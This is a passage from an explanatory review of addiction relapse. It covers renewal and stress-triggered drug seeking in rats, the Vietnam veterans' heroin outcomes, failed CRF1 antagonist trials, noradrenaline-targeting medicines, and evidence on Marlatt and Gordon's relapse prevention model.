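If extinction is tied to the place where it happened, moving anywhere else should revive the old behaviour to some extent. Researchers test this with the AAB design and with the ABC design, in which learning, extinction and testing each happen in a different setting. A patient who leaves a clinic for an unfamiliar town is like a rat in the ABC design, while a patient who goes home is more like one in the ABA design.

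Bouton and colleagues found renewal with all three designs. Pressing rose more than tenfold in the ABA group and by 67% in the AAB group. Increasing the number of extinction sessions from 4 to 12 did not noticeably weaken AAB renewal.

In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, Khoo, Sciascia and colleagues (2020) found weaker results outside the old setting. They taught rats that a sound predicted alcohol or sugar water, then counted how often the rats went to the drinking port when they heard it. Each design included 12 alcohol-trained and 11 sugar-trained rats.

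| Design | Bouton and colleagues: lever pressing for food | Khoo and colleagues: response to a sound for alcohol or sugar |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | More than a tenfold increase | 19 of 23 rats responded more |
| AAB | 67% increase | 6 of 23 rats responded more |
| ABC | Renewal occurred | 15 of 23 rats responded more |

Khoo and colleagues' ABC result narrowly missed statistical significance, and they estimate that the effect was three to four times smaller than ABA renewal. In the AAB design, the alcohol-trained rats responded less in the new setting.

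Khoo and colleagues also list earlier experiments, three of which, including Crombag and Shaham's, tested for AAB renewal with heroin, cocaine or both and did not find it. Most of the positive results came from experiments with food. Bouton and colleagues had given their rats food in both settings before training, so setting B was not neutral at the test. For drugs, there is strong evidence that returning to the old place revives drug seeking, but little evidence that a change of place alone does. If people resemble rats in this respect, moving to a new town after treatment should carry less risk of renewal than going home.

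Few people quit through extinction. Patients more often quit because of the consequences of drug use, and renewal also occurs in rats that stop because they are punished. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which rats press a lever for a drug in setting A and then receive shocks for pressing it in setting B. They stop pressing in B but resume when they return to A. A person who quits because of trouble with an employer or the police may be similarly vulnerable on returning to a place where drug use never led to such trouble.

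Therapists see renewal in people too, though the clearest figures concern challenging behaviour, such as aggression, rather than drug use. *Renewal of challenging behavior in an intensive outpatient clinic* covers 98 people treated for such behaviour. The behaviour returned after about 25% of changes in setting, therapist or task by one criterion, and about 40% by another. A new therapist or task can therefore trigger renewal, as well as a new setting.

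### When the drug is available again

In renewal tests, as in reinstatement tests, the drug is not available. To study the next stage, called reacquisition, researchers make the drug available again and measure how quickly the animal resumes taking it.

Extinction training delays reacquisition only briefly. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues report that longer extinction training did not significantly lengthen the initial delay in the alcohol experiment in which rats with and without the training ended up responding about equally. The rats resumed responding in any setting, but they started sooner in the old one.

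The researchers also tested how hard the rats would work for alcohol by requiring more and more presses for each delivery. Rats that had gone through extinction gave up earlier than rats that had not, so extinction had some lasting effect. But both groups worked harder than they had when they first learned to press for alcohol.

Most reacquisition experiments have used alcohol, and few of those with other drugs have varied the setting. Some treatments may work better than extinction once a drug is available. In one experiment, buprenorphine reduced the return to oxycodone taking in male and female rats. Keeping cocaine-trained rats in more stimulating cages also reduced reacquisition. But these cages reduce cocaine craving only while the rats live in them, so a patient might need lasting changes at home.

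### US soldiers and heroin in Vietnam

In 1971 two members of Congress reported that 10–15% of US servicemen in Vietnam were addicted to heroin. The military began testing the urine of everyone about to go home. Men who tested positive had to go through detoxification, which delayed their return by two weeks. The government also commissioned the researcher Lee Robins to find out what happened to the men afterwards.

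*Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) describes how Robins and colleagues selected a random sample of 450 enlisted men who returned in September 1971, and another 450 who had tested positive for opiates that month. They interviewed 95% of the men 8 to 12 months after their return and obtained urine samples from 92%. The urine results generally agreed with what the men said.

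In the random sample, 34% had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% had used it enough to have withdrawal symptoms for at least two days. After returning, 10% used heroin at least once, but just under 1% became addicted. Even if all of these men had been addicted in Vietnam, they made up only about one in twenty of the men addicted there. Over three years, 5% of the veterans were addicted at some point, or at most a quarter of those addicted in Vietnam. At the time, US follow-ups of treated heroin addicts showed that more than 90% returned to heroin within a year. That figure counts any use, so the 10% of veterans who used heroin after returning is a closer comparison than the 1% who became addicted.

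Treatment does not seem to explain the difference. Waldorf and Biernacki report in *Natural Recovery from Heroin Addiction* that untreated veterans did about as well as treated ones.

A popular explanation is that the men recovered because they left behind the places, people and routines they associated with heroin. This fits the renewal experiments, in which drug seeking returned when rats went back to the old setting. But the veterans' lives also changed in many other ways at the time, and several of those changes could also have helped them recover.

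Heroin in Vietnam was about 90% pure and cost $6 for a day's supply, while a bag in the United States was about 10% pure and cost $20. Most veterans said they could easily get heroin at home, so the main change was in price and purity.

Of the men who used heroin in Vietnam, 67% mainly smoked it, 24% sniffed it and 9% injected it. Heroin in the US was weak and expensive, so injecting was the most efficient way to use it. This probably discouraged many men who had only smoked heroin from using it after they returned. Most users in Vietnam had used heroin less than daily and for under a year. Waldorf and Biernacki warn that these men may not be typical of US heroin addicts, most of whom injected.

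**Age.** Many of the men were only 19 or 20. Their youth may have mattered mostly because it had left them little time to develop a long addiction. Young people also often give up drugs as they get older, but heroin use fell too quickly for a few months of ageing to explain it.

The men said they used heroin to get high and to cope with boredom, homesickness and poor sleep. Going home from the war removed some of these reasons. They generally used it behind the lines or on leave, so fear during combat is unlikely to have been the main trigger.

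The Vietnam War exposed many men to heroin who would probably never have tried it at home. Those who became addicted again after they returned tended to have used opiates or other illegal drugs before the war and to have injected heroin in Vietnam. The few who then sought treatment relapsed as often as patients from the Lexington hospital, so distance from Vietnam gave them little protection.

A change of setting also doesn't easily explain the veterans' use of other drugs. They kept using cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates at similar rates after they returned, even though they had left the setting where they used those drugs too. Some had used them at home before the war, so home may have had cues for using them, but prices and social attitudes more easily explain why only heroin use fell. The veterans said they avoided heroin because they feared addiction, illness, arrest and the disapproval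 of friends and family.

Some men may have stopped using heroin even before they left Vietnam. Waldorf and Biernacki's figures include 76 men who had been dependent there but whom the urine tests did not detect. Unless they evaded the tests, they had given up heroin while it was still cheap and widely available.

Some drug problems continued after the men came home. Within three years, more than a third of the veterans had a serious alcohol problem, and such problems were especially common among those who had used heroin in Vietnam. Some seem to have been heavy drinkers who switched to heroin when alcohol was harder to get, then switched back. Rumi Price and colleagues later followed up veterans and other men of their generation, and PsychiatryOnline's *Vietnam-Era Drug Problems Last for Decades, Study Finds* (2001) reports that some drug problems persisted into middle age.

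The Vietnam study is strong evidence that heroin addiction can end quickly when circumstances change, but it cannot show how much of the recovery came from leaving drug cues behind. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar men in the old setting and a new one, with the same heroin prices and social pressures in both.

### Smokers and drinkers in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can hold price and access constant. The psychologist Cynthia Conklin showed smokers photographs of places where people often smoke, such as bars, with no cigarettes or ashtrays in view. These photographs made the smokers crave a cigarette more than photographs of places where people rarely smoke. Photographs of the places where they themselves smoked had an especially strong effect.

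Drinkers likewise report more craving in a virtual bar than in a neutral virtual room. But a virtual bar usually contains drinks, so this comparison does not separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the drinks. These experiments show that a familiar setting can make people want a drug, but they do not test whether the craving leads to drug use. They also do not test renewal, because none of them put people through extinction first.

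### Tolerance in an unfamiliar place

Crombag and Shaham, citing the psychologist Shepard Siegel, note that settings also affect how strongly the body responds to a drug. Siegel found that tolerance is partly learned. When someone repeatedly takes heroin in the same room, the room becomes a cue for the drug, and the body begins to counteract the drug's effects in advance. This response is weaker in an unfamiliar place, so the usual dose has a larger effect and can be fatal. In Siegel's experiments, heroin-tolerant rats were more likely to die from a large dose in an unfamiliar room than in the room where they usually received the drug.

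It is harder to establish how many human overdoses happen this way. Survivors' accounts depend on memory, and a familiar dose can also cause an overdose if the batch is unusually strong or the drug is mixed with alcohol. People who have just completed detoxification have lost much of their tolerance and are at risk wherever they use. Moving to a new town might make them less likely to return to heroin, but it could also make the first dose more dangerous if they do.

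## Stress and the return to drug use

Rats that have stopped pressing a lever for a drug often start again after a few minutes of mild electric shocks. In people, recalling a stressful event can increase craving, and in some studies, patients with a stronger response relapsed sooner. Medicines based on the rat experiments have had mixed results, and it is still unclear how often stress causes relapse.

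A stressor is a challenging, threatening or overwhelming event. It can come from inside the body, like pain or lack of sleep, or from outside, like the loss of a job. The stress response is the resulting changes in body, brain, mood and behaviour. The word "stress" is used loosely for both the stressor and the response. In *Stress and substance use disorders*, Sinha (2024) divides the response into a resting baseline, a reaction and a recovery. Stressors disrupt this cycle most when they are intense, repeated, unpredictable or beyond the person's control.

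### The hormonal response and the brain's own stress signals

The nervous system raises heart rate and blood pressure within seconds of a stressor. A slower response runs through the hypothalamus, the pituitary gland and the adrenal glands, together called the HPA axis:

1. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, releases corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF), also known as CRH.
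2. CRF makes the pituitary gland, just below the hypothalamus, release the hormone ACTH into the blood.
3. ACTH makes the adrenal glands, above the kidneys, release cortisol. Rats release a similar hormone, corticosterone.
4. Cortisol helps the body draw on stored energy. It also acts on the brain and pituitary to reduce the release of CRF and ACTH, which helps end the response.

CRF also carries signals between neurons elsewhere in the brain. *Alcohol Dependence Induces CRF Sensitivity in Female Central Amygdala GABA Synapses* explains that neurons in the central amygdala, which processes stress and anxiety, make and release their own CRF. It acts on two types of receptor, CRF1 and CRF2. The central amygdala and a connected region, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST), are part of the extended amygdala. Neurons in the brainstem also supply the extended amygdala with noradrenaline,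 a chemical messenger that increases alertness and arousal.

### Footshock and heroin seeking

The first experiment to show that footshock revives heroin seeking appeared in 1995. Male and female rats could press a lever for heroin for 12 hours a day over 12 days, then went through one to two weeks of extinction. The researchers then gave them ten minutes of half-second shocks, about 40 seconds apart on average, and returned the lever. The rats resumed pressing, much as they did after a priming dose of heroin. Shocks still had this effect after another four to six weeks without the drug.

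The researchers also tested whether any unpleasant state would revive heroin seeking. They gave rats morphine and then naltrexone, which blocks opioids and causes sudden withdrawal. The withdrawal did not revive heroin seeking. In other rats that had never been given a drug before, both the shocks and morphine increased dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, and naltrexone reversed the effect of morphine. The researchers suggested that stressors revive drug seeking by activating some of the same brain systems as heroin. A brief withdrawal caused by an injection is a poor model of a patient's several days of withdrawal, so the result does not rule out a role for withdrawal in human relapse.

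Shaham (1997), in *Corticotropin-Releasing Factor, but Not Corticosterone*, tested whether shock revives heroin seeking through the adrenal hormone corticosterone or through CRF in the brain. Removing the adrenal glands seemed to strengthen the effect of shock, and metyrapone, a drug that stops the body making corticosterone, did not weaken it. Injecting CRF into the fluid-filled spaces of the brain revived heroin seeking without any shock, and injecting a CRF blocker there reduced the effect of shock.

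Metyrapone alone also strongly revived heroin seeking. The drug lowers corticosterone, which makes this result puzzling, but it also activates the central amygdala and may itself act as a stressor.

Later experiments suggest that noradrenaline acts before CRF. Injecting noradrenaline into the brain revives cocaine seeking, and a CRF blocker reduces this effect. Clonidine, which reduces noradrenaline release, does not stop injected CRF from reviving cocaine seeking. A shock therefore probably triggers noradrenaline release in the extended amygdala, which activates CRF there. CRF then affects the dopamine neurons that help drive drug seeking.

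### When stress revives drug seeking in rats

Footshock revives the seeking of heroin, cocaine, alcohol, nicotine and methamphetamine, but its effect depends on several conditions:

- **Place.** Shocks revived heroin seeking when rats received them in the box where they had taken heroin, but not when they received them in an unfamiliar place.
- **Drug cues.** In one experiment, shocks revived cocaine seeking only if pressing the lever still produced the cue that had accompanied cocaine.
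- **Time since the last dose.** Shocks had no effect one day after the last heroin session. They did after 6, 12, 25 and 66 days, and most strongly after 6 or 12.
- **Amount of past use.** The effect is stronger in rats that had the drug for 6 to 11 hours a day than in rats that had it for one or two.

Stress may make people relapse partly by strengthening their response to drug cues. If so, a quarrel in the kitchen where someone used to drink would be more likely to cause a relapse than the same quarrel in a hospital ward.

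Whether stress revives drug seeking also depends on the kind of stressor. A day without food revives heroin seeking, but restraint in an unfamiliar place does not. In one experiment, defeat by another rat did not revive alcohol seeking, but cues the rats had learned to associate with defeat revived it modestly. Some stressors may have no effect because a frightened rat freezes and cannot press a lever.

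Many researchers use yohimbine, a drug that increases noradrenaline release and causes anxiety, in place of a physical stressor. But yohimbine may increase lever pressing whether or not a rat has learned to press for a drug, so these experiments are weaker evidence about stress.

Repeated stress can also increase drug taking when the drug is available. Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which rats that were restrained four times during abstinence from nicotine later took more of it than unstressed rats did. Two sessions of restraint made no difference.

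### Stress imagery and relapse in patients

In 1999 Rajita Sinha and colleagues introduced a method for studying how stress affects craving in patients with cocaine dependence. Each patient describes a stressful event from their own life, a situation in which they used cocaine, and a relaxing scene. The researchers turn each description into a script. In separate sessions, the patient listens to each script and imagines the scene. Because each patient hears all three, the comparison does not depend on differences between patients.

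In one study, cocaine-dependent patients used scripts to imagine stressful situations, drug use and relaxing scenes. The stress and drug scripts both increased craving, anxiety, pulse, ACTH, cortisol and noradrenaline more than the relaxing scripts did. This is good evidence that stress can cause craving, at least for a short time. But the craving may not be specific to stress, since imagining drug use had much the same effects.

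Researchers have followed patients after such tests to see who relapsed. In a study of alcohol-dependent inpatients, those who craved alcohol more after the stress or alcohol script relapsed sooner. Patients who released more cortisol relative to ACTH while relaxed, which suggests unusually sensitive adrenal glands, also relapsed sooner.

*Reactivity to laboratory stress provocation predicts relapse to cocaine* reports a similar study in which 72.3% of the participants relapsed to cocaine within about a month. The researchers had given them an injection of CRH, exposed them to drug cues, and put them through the Trier test, in which a person gives a speech and does mental arithmetic in front of an audience. People who reported more craving and stress after the injection and the drug cues were more likely to use cocaine. After the Trier test, however, people with a weaker hormonal response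 were more likely to use it.

In Sinha's account of addiction, heavy drug use and repeated withdrawal can keep the HPA axis active at rest while reducing its response to a new stressor. For example, a healthy person's cortisol might rise from 10 to 20 units during a speech, while a patient's rises from 15 to 17. Patients with this pattern often feel more distressed than healthy people. The pattern has appeared with several drugs, but the theory is hard to test if either more or less cortisol can count as a sign of risk. A stronger test would specify in advance which measure should predict relapse, and in which patients.

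Childhood abuse and other adversity are associated with similar changes in the stress response and with a higher risk of addiction. Some patients may therefore have had an altered stress response before they used a drug.

### Why CRF1 blockers failed in alcohol patients

The rat experiments made CRF an obvious target for a medicine. In *CP-154,526, a selective, non-peptide antagonist of the corticotropin-releasing factor1 receptor*, Shaham, Erb and Leung (1998) found that blocking CRF1 receptors reduced the effect of shock on heroin and cocaine seeking. They suggested that drugs that block these receptors might help treat relapse. *Anti-stress neuropharmacological mechanisms and targets for addiction treatment* lists similar results for alcohol and nicotine.

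*The corticotropin releasing hormone-1 (CRH1) receptor antagonist pexacerfont in alcohol dependence* (2015) reports a trial with 54 anxious inpatients who had completed alcohol withdrawal. Researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or to pexacerfont, at 300 mg a day for a week and then 100 mg a day for 23 days. Pexacerfont had no effect on anxiety, on brain responses, or on craving after stressful or alcohol-related cues. The dose was probably high enough. The researchers measured the drug in the spinal fluid of ten other patients on the same doses and estimated that it occupied close to 90% of CRH1 receptors in the brain.

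A second trial, registered as *CRF1 Antagonist GSK561679 in Alcoholism* (2010), tested verucerfont in anxious, alcohol-dependent women. It enrolled 44 women, and the published analysis covers 39. They took 350 mg of the drug or a placebo every evening for three weeks. Researchers measured their craving after personalized stress and alcohol scripts, and after a Trier social stress test combined with alcohol cues. Verucerfont did not reduce craving. According to Healio's *CRHR1 antagonist ineffective for PTSD in women* (2016), the drug also had little or no effect on post-traumatic stress disorder. GSK561679 is the code name for verucerfont, though some reviews count it as a third failed drug.

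The pexacerfont team suggested that the drug may have failed because it detaches from the receptor too quickly. The verucerfont trial counts against this explanation. Verucerfont detaches slowly and strongly reduced the hormonal response to a test injection of CRF, but it left craving unchanged.

The choice of patients does not obviously explain the results either. *Interaction between corticotropin-releasing factor, orexin, and dynorphin in the infralimbic cortex* describes experiments in which CRF1 blockers reduced drinking in alcohol-dependent rodents but not in non-dependent ones. Both trials recruited anxious, alcohol-dependent people, who should therefore have been good candidates. *Genetic and Environmental Determinants of Stress Responding* raises the possibility that only people with certain genes or a very stressful past would benefit. The trials were too small to rule this out.

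Long treatment may also weaken the effect. Most rat experiments used a single injection, but the patients had taken the medicine for weeks before their craving tests. *An Update on CRF Mechanisms Underlying Alcohol Use Disorders and Dependence* lists experiments in which pumps released CRF1 blockers continuously into animals' brains. One blocker reduced heavy drinking only on the first day, and another did not reduce it at all. These experiments measured drinking rather than stress-triggered alcohol seeking. Still, if the same applies to people, the drugs would be of little use as a daily treatment.

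In the rat experiments, the animals received real shocks and pressed a lever, whereas patients in the trials imagined a stressful event or gave a speech, then rated their craving in a hospital where they could not drink. A medicine could conceivably prevent relapse without changing those ratings. Even so, two drugs with different properties failed in the patients most likely to benefit, which makes it doubtful that CRF1 receptors contribute much to stress-related alcohol craving in people.

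### Drugs that act on noradrenaline

Clonidine, lofexidine and guanfacine activate alpha-2 receptors, which reduces noradrenaline release. Erb, Hitchcott and colleagues, in *Alpha-2 adrenergic receptor agonists block stress-induced reinstatement of cocaine seeking*, found that clonidine, lofexidine and a related drug stopped shocks, but not a priming dose of cocaine, from reviving cocaine seeking in rats. Sedation is a possible concern, because in a nicotine experiment the lowest effective dose of clonidine also slightly reduced pressing for food. But clonidine injected into the central amygdala reduced stress-triggered nicotine seeking without affecting pressing for food.

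Prazosin and doxazosin instead block the alpha-1 receptors that noradrenaline acts on. The table gives the main results from laboratory studies and smaller trials in people.

| Medicine | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lofexidine, 2.4 mg a day | Opioid users taking naltrexone | Less craving after stress and drug cues; better relapse outcomes in a pilot trial |
| Clonidine, 0.1 or 0.2 mg | Cocaine users | Less craving after stress and drug cues |
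| Guanfacine, 3 mg a day | Smokers | Less craving and less smoking after stress |
| Guanfacine, 2 or 3 mg a day | Cocaine users | Less cocaine craving in women but not in men |
| Guanfacine, one 2 mg dose | Cocaine users | No effect on craving |
| Prazosin, 16 mg a day | Alcohol patients | Less craving after stress |

Two larger trials measured relapse over several months. In one, researchers gave clonidine to 61 heroin users and a placebo to 57 others for 14 weeks. All of them were taking buprenorphine and had already achieved some abstinence. The time to a first lapse was 35 days with clonidine and 25 with the placebo, with a missed urine test counted as a lapse. Once a person had lapsed, clonidine made no difference to relapse, defined as consecutive lapses. This matches the rat results, in which drugs like clonidine blocked the effect of stress but not the effect of the addictive drug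 itself.

In the other trial, patients taking naltrexone for opioid addiction also took guanfacine or a placebo for six months, with 75 people in each group. Those on guanfacine reported less stress and craving but relapsed just as often. Their dose, 1 mg a day, was a third of the dose that seems to work in laboratory studies. Still, the result shows that lowering reported stress and craving does not necessarily prevent relapse.

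Sinha reports that prazosin reduced drinking more than a placebo did, but only in patients with more severe withdrawal symptoms, and that doxazosin reduced cocaine use in people seeking treatment. Sinha argues that clinicians should match such medicines to patients whose stress response is most disrupted. That is reasonable, but an effect found in only one subgroup needs to be tested in a new trial that enrols such patients from the start.

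These medicines may not work by blocking the stress pathway found in rats. In that pathway, CRF acts after noradrenaline, so a CRF1 blocker should work about as well as a drug that reduces noradrenaline, but in people the noradrenaline drugs have done better. They have also reduced craving after drug cues, which they generally did not do in rats. They may simply calm people, or drug cues may be stressful for patients trying to abstain.

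Blocking cortisol may also help, even though corticosterone was not necessary for the effect of shock in rats. Researchers gave 56 alcohol-dependent people either mifepristone, which blocks cortisol's receptors, or a placebo for a week. Those who took mifepristone craved alcohol less in response to alcohol cues, and drank less during that week and the next. Cortisol could therefore affect how much people drink without being the signal through which a sudden stressor triggers relapse.

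### Whether stress causes relapse

Most of the evidence from daily life is correlational. People who experience severe stress after alcohol treatment relapse more often than those who do not, but studies that follow people over time have had mixed results.

A third factor, such as the severity of addiction, can produce a correlation between stress and relapse even if stress has no effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with severe addiction, 60 go through a major stressor, and the relapse rate is 70% with or without one. In another group of 100 patients with mild addiction, 20 go through a major stressor, and the relapse rate is 30% with or without one. Across both groups, 48 of the 80 stressed patients relapse (60%), compared with 52 of the 120 others (43%), entirely because a larger share of the stressed patients have severe addiction.

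Relapse can also cause stress. A person who has started drinking again may lose a job or quarrel with a partner, and later remember those events as the reason for the relapse. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording stressors before anyone relapses, but that doesn't account for differences in addiction severity, poverty or mental health.

The laboratory studies support part of the causal claim by showing experimentally that stress scripts increase craving in the same person. The link between a patient's craving in the laboratory and later relapse is still a correlation, because researchers do not assign patients to crave more or less. The smoking experiment went beyond craving and measured drug use after stress, but its participants were current smokers, not people who had quit.

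The clonidine trial comes closer to testing whether stress causes relapse, because researchers assigned the medicine at random and measured lapses in daily life. But clonidine reduced craving in general as well as during stress, so the ten-day delay may have had little to do with stress. A more direct test would reduce patients' stressors, for instance by randomly offering some of them help with debt or housing as they leave treatment. Researchers could then record stress in both groups and compare their relapse rates over the following year.

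## High-risk situations and relapse prevention therapy

Relapse prevention is a form of cognitive behavioural therapy in which patients learn to recognise and cope with the situations most likely to make them drink or use drugs again. It is based on a model by the psychologists Alan Marlatt and Judith Gordon, which tries to explain why one former drinker may go to a bar after an argument while another goes for a long walk. Parts of the model have done badly in tests, but patients who receive the therapy do better than patients who receive no treatment.

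### From a high-risk situation to a relapse

In the model, a high-risk situation is a circumstance that threatens a person's sense of control over abstinence. Larimer and colleagues describe the steps that can follow. Suppose a man who has not drunk for six weeks quarrels with his brother at a wedding:

1. **Coping.** He could leave, phone a friend or remind himself that the anger will pass. If this works, he becomes more confident about the next difficult evening.
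2. **Confidence.** If he has no good response, he begins to doubt that he can stay sober. Psychologists use the term self-efficacy for confidence in handling a particular situation.
3. **Expected effects.** He expects a drink to calm him down and gives little thought to the next morning.
4. **Lapse.** With low confidence and high hopes of the drink, he takes one.
5. **Abstinence violation effect.** He reacts to having broken his own rule, and this reaction helps determine whether he stops at one drink.

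The abstinence violation effect combines a person's emotional reaction to a lapse with his explanation for it. A man who drinks after quitting feels guilt and shame, which another drink would relieve. If he blames the lapse on a lack of willpower, he sees the cause as internal, permanent and beyond his control, so there seems little point in trying to stop. If he decides instead that he lapsed because he went to a wedding with a free bar and no plan, he can make a plan for the next one.

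Marlatt and Witkiewitz (2005), in *Relapse Prevention for Alcohol and Drug Problems*, cite studies in which this reaction predicted relapse among drinkers, smokers and cannabis users. But people don't reliably remember how they reacted. Donovan (2005), in *Assessment of Addictive Behaviors for Relapse Prevention*, describes a study that compared smokers' reports just after a lapse with their recollections roughly three months later. Those who had since smoked on more days overestimated how much the lapse had made them feel like giving up their attempt to quit. Studies that rely on recall can therefore make the effect look stronger than it was.

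An experiment from 1973 supports the step about expected effects. Alcohol-dependent people who unknowingly drank alcohol did not go on to drink more than social drinkers did. They did drink more when they were given a placebo they believed was alcohol. In drug priming in rats, by contrast, the drug itself revives drug seeking. The 1973 experiment covered only a short period of drinking, so it does not rule out a priming effect of alcohol over a whole evening.

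Marlatt and Gordon also examined how people come to be in high-risk situations. Someone whose days are almost entirely taken up by duties may come to feel that they have earned a drink. They may then make "apparently irrelevant decisions", such as buying a bottle of spirits in case guests visit. Each decision seems harmless, but together they make a lapse likely.

### The original interviews

Marlatt developed the list of high-risk situations from interviews with men treated for alcoholism. *Clinical Guidelines for Implementing Relapse Prevention Therapy* (Marlatt, Parks and Witkiewitz, 2002) traces the list to a study of aversion therapy, which pairs alcohol with something unpleasant. Within three months of treatment, 48 of 65 patients had drunk at least once. Interviewers asked them about the situation, their main reason for taking the first drink, their thoughts and feelings, and any outside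 events that had prompted it. Marlatt and Witkiewitz instead give the number of men interviewed as 70.

The researchers sorted the answers into eight categories, which they later revised to cover smoking and heroin use:

| Class | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within the person, or a reaction to events | Negative emotions | Feeling lonely in an empty house |
| | Negative physical states | Withdrawal, pain or tiredness |
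| | Positive emotions | Wanting to get high on holiday |
| | Testing personal control | Trying one drink to see what happens |
| | Urges and temptations | Walking past a bar |
| Between people | Conflict | An argument with a partner |
| | Social pressure | A friend offering a drink |
| | Positive emotions in company | Celebrating with others |

In the first interviews, 37% of the men named negative emotions as the main trigger. Larimer and colleagues report that negative emotions and conflict together accounted for more than half of the episodes in Marlatt and Gordon's analysis, and social pressure for more than 20%. Psychological Self-Help, an online book, gives similar figures of 35% for negative emotions, 16% for conflict and 20% for social pressure. The other five categories make up the remaining 29%.

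Two raters independently classified 20 of the descriptions and agreed on 19 (95%). This agreement is promising, but 20 descriptions are too few to show that researchers elsewhere would classify lapses the same way.

### The Relapse Replication and Extension Project

The US National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism funded a much larger test, whose results were published in 1996. Teams at Brown University, the Research Institute on Addictions and the University of New Mexico recruited 563 people seeking treatment for alcohol problems. The participants attended inpatient and outpatient programmes, all of which aimed at abstinence. Researchers asked them about an earlier return to drinking, then interviewed them every two months for a year. During that year, 82% of the outpatients and 73% of the inpatients had at least one drink.

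Marlatt and his colleagues trained the raters at all three centres. A rater assigned each episode to one of the two classes, then to one of the eight categories, and then, for most categories, to a subcategory such as anger or another negative emotion. The rater could choose only one cause per episode.

*The Reliability of Marlatt Taxonomy for Classifying Relapses* (Longabaugh, 1996) compared how raters at the three centres classified 149 episodes. Despite the raters' training, their agreement was too inconsistent for research. In *Looking forward and back to relapse* (1996), the project's three lead investigators report that agreement was more reasonable, though still variable, when raters used only two of the taxonomy's three levels.

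Careful raters could disagree. The coding rules count a recent argument as conflict between people, and an older one as a negative emotion within the person. If a woman argues with her daughter at lunch, broods about it alone and opens a bottle at midnight, raters have to decide whether an argument twelve hours earlier is recent.

The project also tested whether the situation coded before treatment predicted what happened afterwards. *Predictive validity of Marlatt's relapse taxonomy versus a more general relapse code* (1996) covers 300 people from six treatment centres. The category of the earlier episode did not predict how much they later drank or how soon they started. There was weak evidence that it sometimes predicted the type of situation in which they next drank. A more general coding system was no better at predicting drinking, but some of the features it coded tended to recur: being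 alone, being in a family setting, anxiety and depression.

*Construct validation analyses on the Marlatt typology of relapse precipitants* (1996) studied 142 patients, comparing the coded cause of an earlier relapse with the cause of the first drink after entering treatment, and with questionnaires and diagnoses. The results supported only one of the researchers' predictions. The paper concluded that the causes of a person's lapses are only modestly consistent from one occasion to the next.

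*What predicts relapse?* (1996) found more support for other parts of the model. It followed 122 outpatients and measured possible causes every two months. Coping, craving, mood, and a group of beliefs that included self-efficacy each predicted who had relapsed at six months, but adverse life events did not. The two best predictors of renewed drinking were poor coping skills and the belief that alcoholism is a disease.

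Larimer and colleagues interpret the second predictor as support for the abstinence violation effect. They argue that people who see alcoholism as a disease and are committed to total abstinence feel worse about a lapse. If so, telling patients that they have a chronic, relapsing disease could make a single drink more dangerous. But these beliefs were not randomly assigned. People who have relapsed many times have more reason to believe that they have a disease, and they may also be more likely to relapse again.

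### The reply and the revised model

Marlatt's side argued that the project had not tested the predictions fairly. Larimer and colleagues point out that the researchers did not establish whether the earlier episode followed a serious attempt to quit or just a few days without alcohol. The reason someone drinks after a short break may be of little use in predicting what would end a serious attempt. This is a good response to the failed predictions, but it does not explain why trained raters disagreed about the same descriptions.

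They also argued that the list of situations is only one part of the model, and that the findings on coping and negative emotion supported the rest. That is true, but it makes the situations themselves less important. Larimer and colleagues accept that how people coped with high-risk situations predicted relapse in the project, but exposure to particular ones did not.

In 2004 Katie Witkiewitz and Marlatt replaced the fixed sequence with a dynamic model. Long-standing risks, such as years of dependence, a family history of alcoholism or lack of support, form the background, while confidence, craving, mood, expectations, coping and drug use affect one another. For example, low confidence can make a person cope badly and drink, which lowers their confidence further. A small change can therefore lead to a sudden relapse, even after a minor cue.

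Marlatt and Witkiewitz support this with catastrophe models, equations in which a gradual change in one factor can cause an abrupt jump in another. In small groups of alcohol patients, these models accounted for 58% of the variation in later drinking among inpatients, compared with 19% for the best linear model, and 83% among outpatients, compared with 14%. In data from Project MATCH, a large US trial of alcohol treatments, the catastrophe model accounted for 77% of the variation in days abstinent over a year, compared with 2% for the linear model.

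A linear model can fit poorly here just because many patients end up at one extreme or the other. If half of a group are abstinent every day and the other half on 20% of days, the average is 60%, although no patient is near that figure. Zywiak and colleagues' drinking records showed a similar split between abstinence and very heavy drinking. A catastrophe model suits such data, but it is flexible enough to also fit chance features of a small sample. A close fit to past drinking is therefore weaker evidence than a correct prediction about new patients. The dynamic model is also harder to refute than the original, because it lets all the factors influence one another and so is compatible with almost any pattern of relapse.

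### More than one cause

Most opioid patients in an Irish study named several causes for their lapse, which a system that allows only one cause per lapse could not record. Ducray, Darker and Smyth (2012), in *Situational and psycho-social factors associated with relapse following residential detoxification*, interviewed 109 people 18 to 36 months after they left a detoxification unit. Of these, 102 had used an opioid at least once since leaving, and 88 of the 102 named more than one major cause of the lapse. The median number of causes was four. Low mood and craving were the most common, each named by 62%, followed by easy access to heroin (48%) and missing the support of the treatment centre (43%).

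A rater who had to choose one cause for a typical patient would discard three others. This could explain some of the disagreement in the US project and some of the inconsistency between one lapse and the next. A patient might feel low, have cravings and be near a dealer before both lapses, but have one classified under "negative emotions" and the other under "urges and temptations".

The Irish interviews have their own weakness, because the patients were recalling events from long before. In the smoking study that Donovan describes, people's recollection of the most important trigger three months later matched their original report only 32% of the time. Later researchers have tried to avoid this problem by collecting reports in daily life as events happen.

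The lead investigators of the US project recommended rating each possible cause on a scale instead of choosing a category, and this approach has produced more consistent results. In *Relapse-onset factors in Project MATCH*, Zywiak, Stout and colleagues analysed answers to a questionnaire about how relapses began and found three broad factors that matched those from other questionnaires.

Relapse remains difficult to predict even without the categories. *Psychological factors predicting patients' risk of relapse after enrollment* (2024) reviews 45 studies of people treated for drugs other than alcohol and tobacco. Few psychological factors predicted relapse. Drug use at the start of treatment was an important predictor for opioids, and there was some evidence that craving and attention problems predicted relapse for some drugs. Psychiatric diagnoses did not predict relapse. More than half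 of the studies had a moderate to high risk of bias, and researchers had rarely examined emotion or motivation.

### What happens in the therapy

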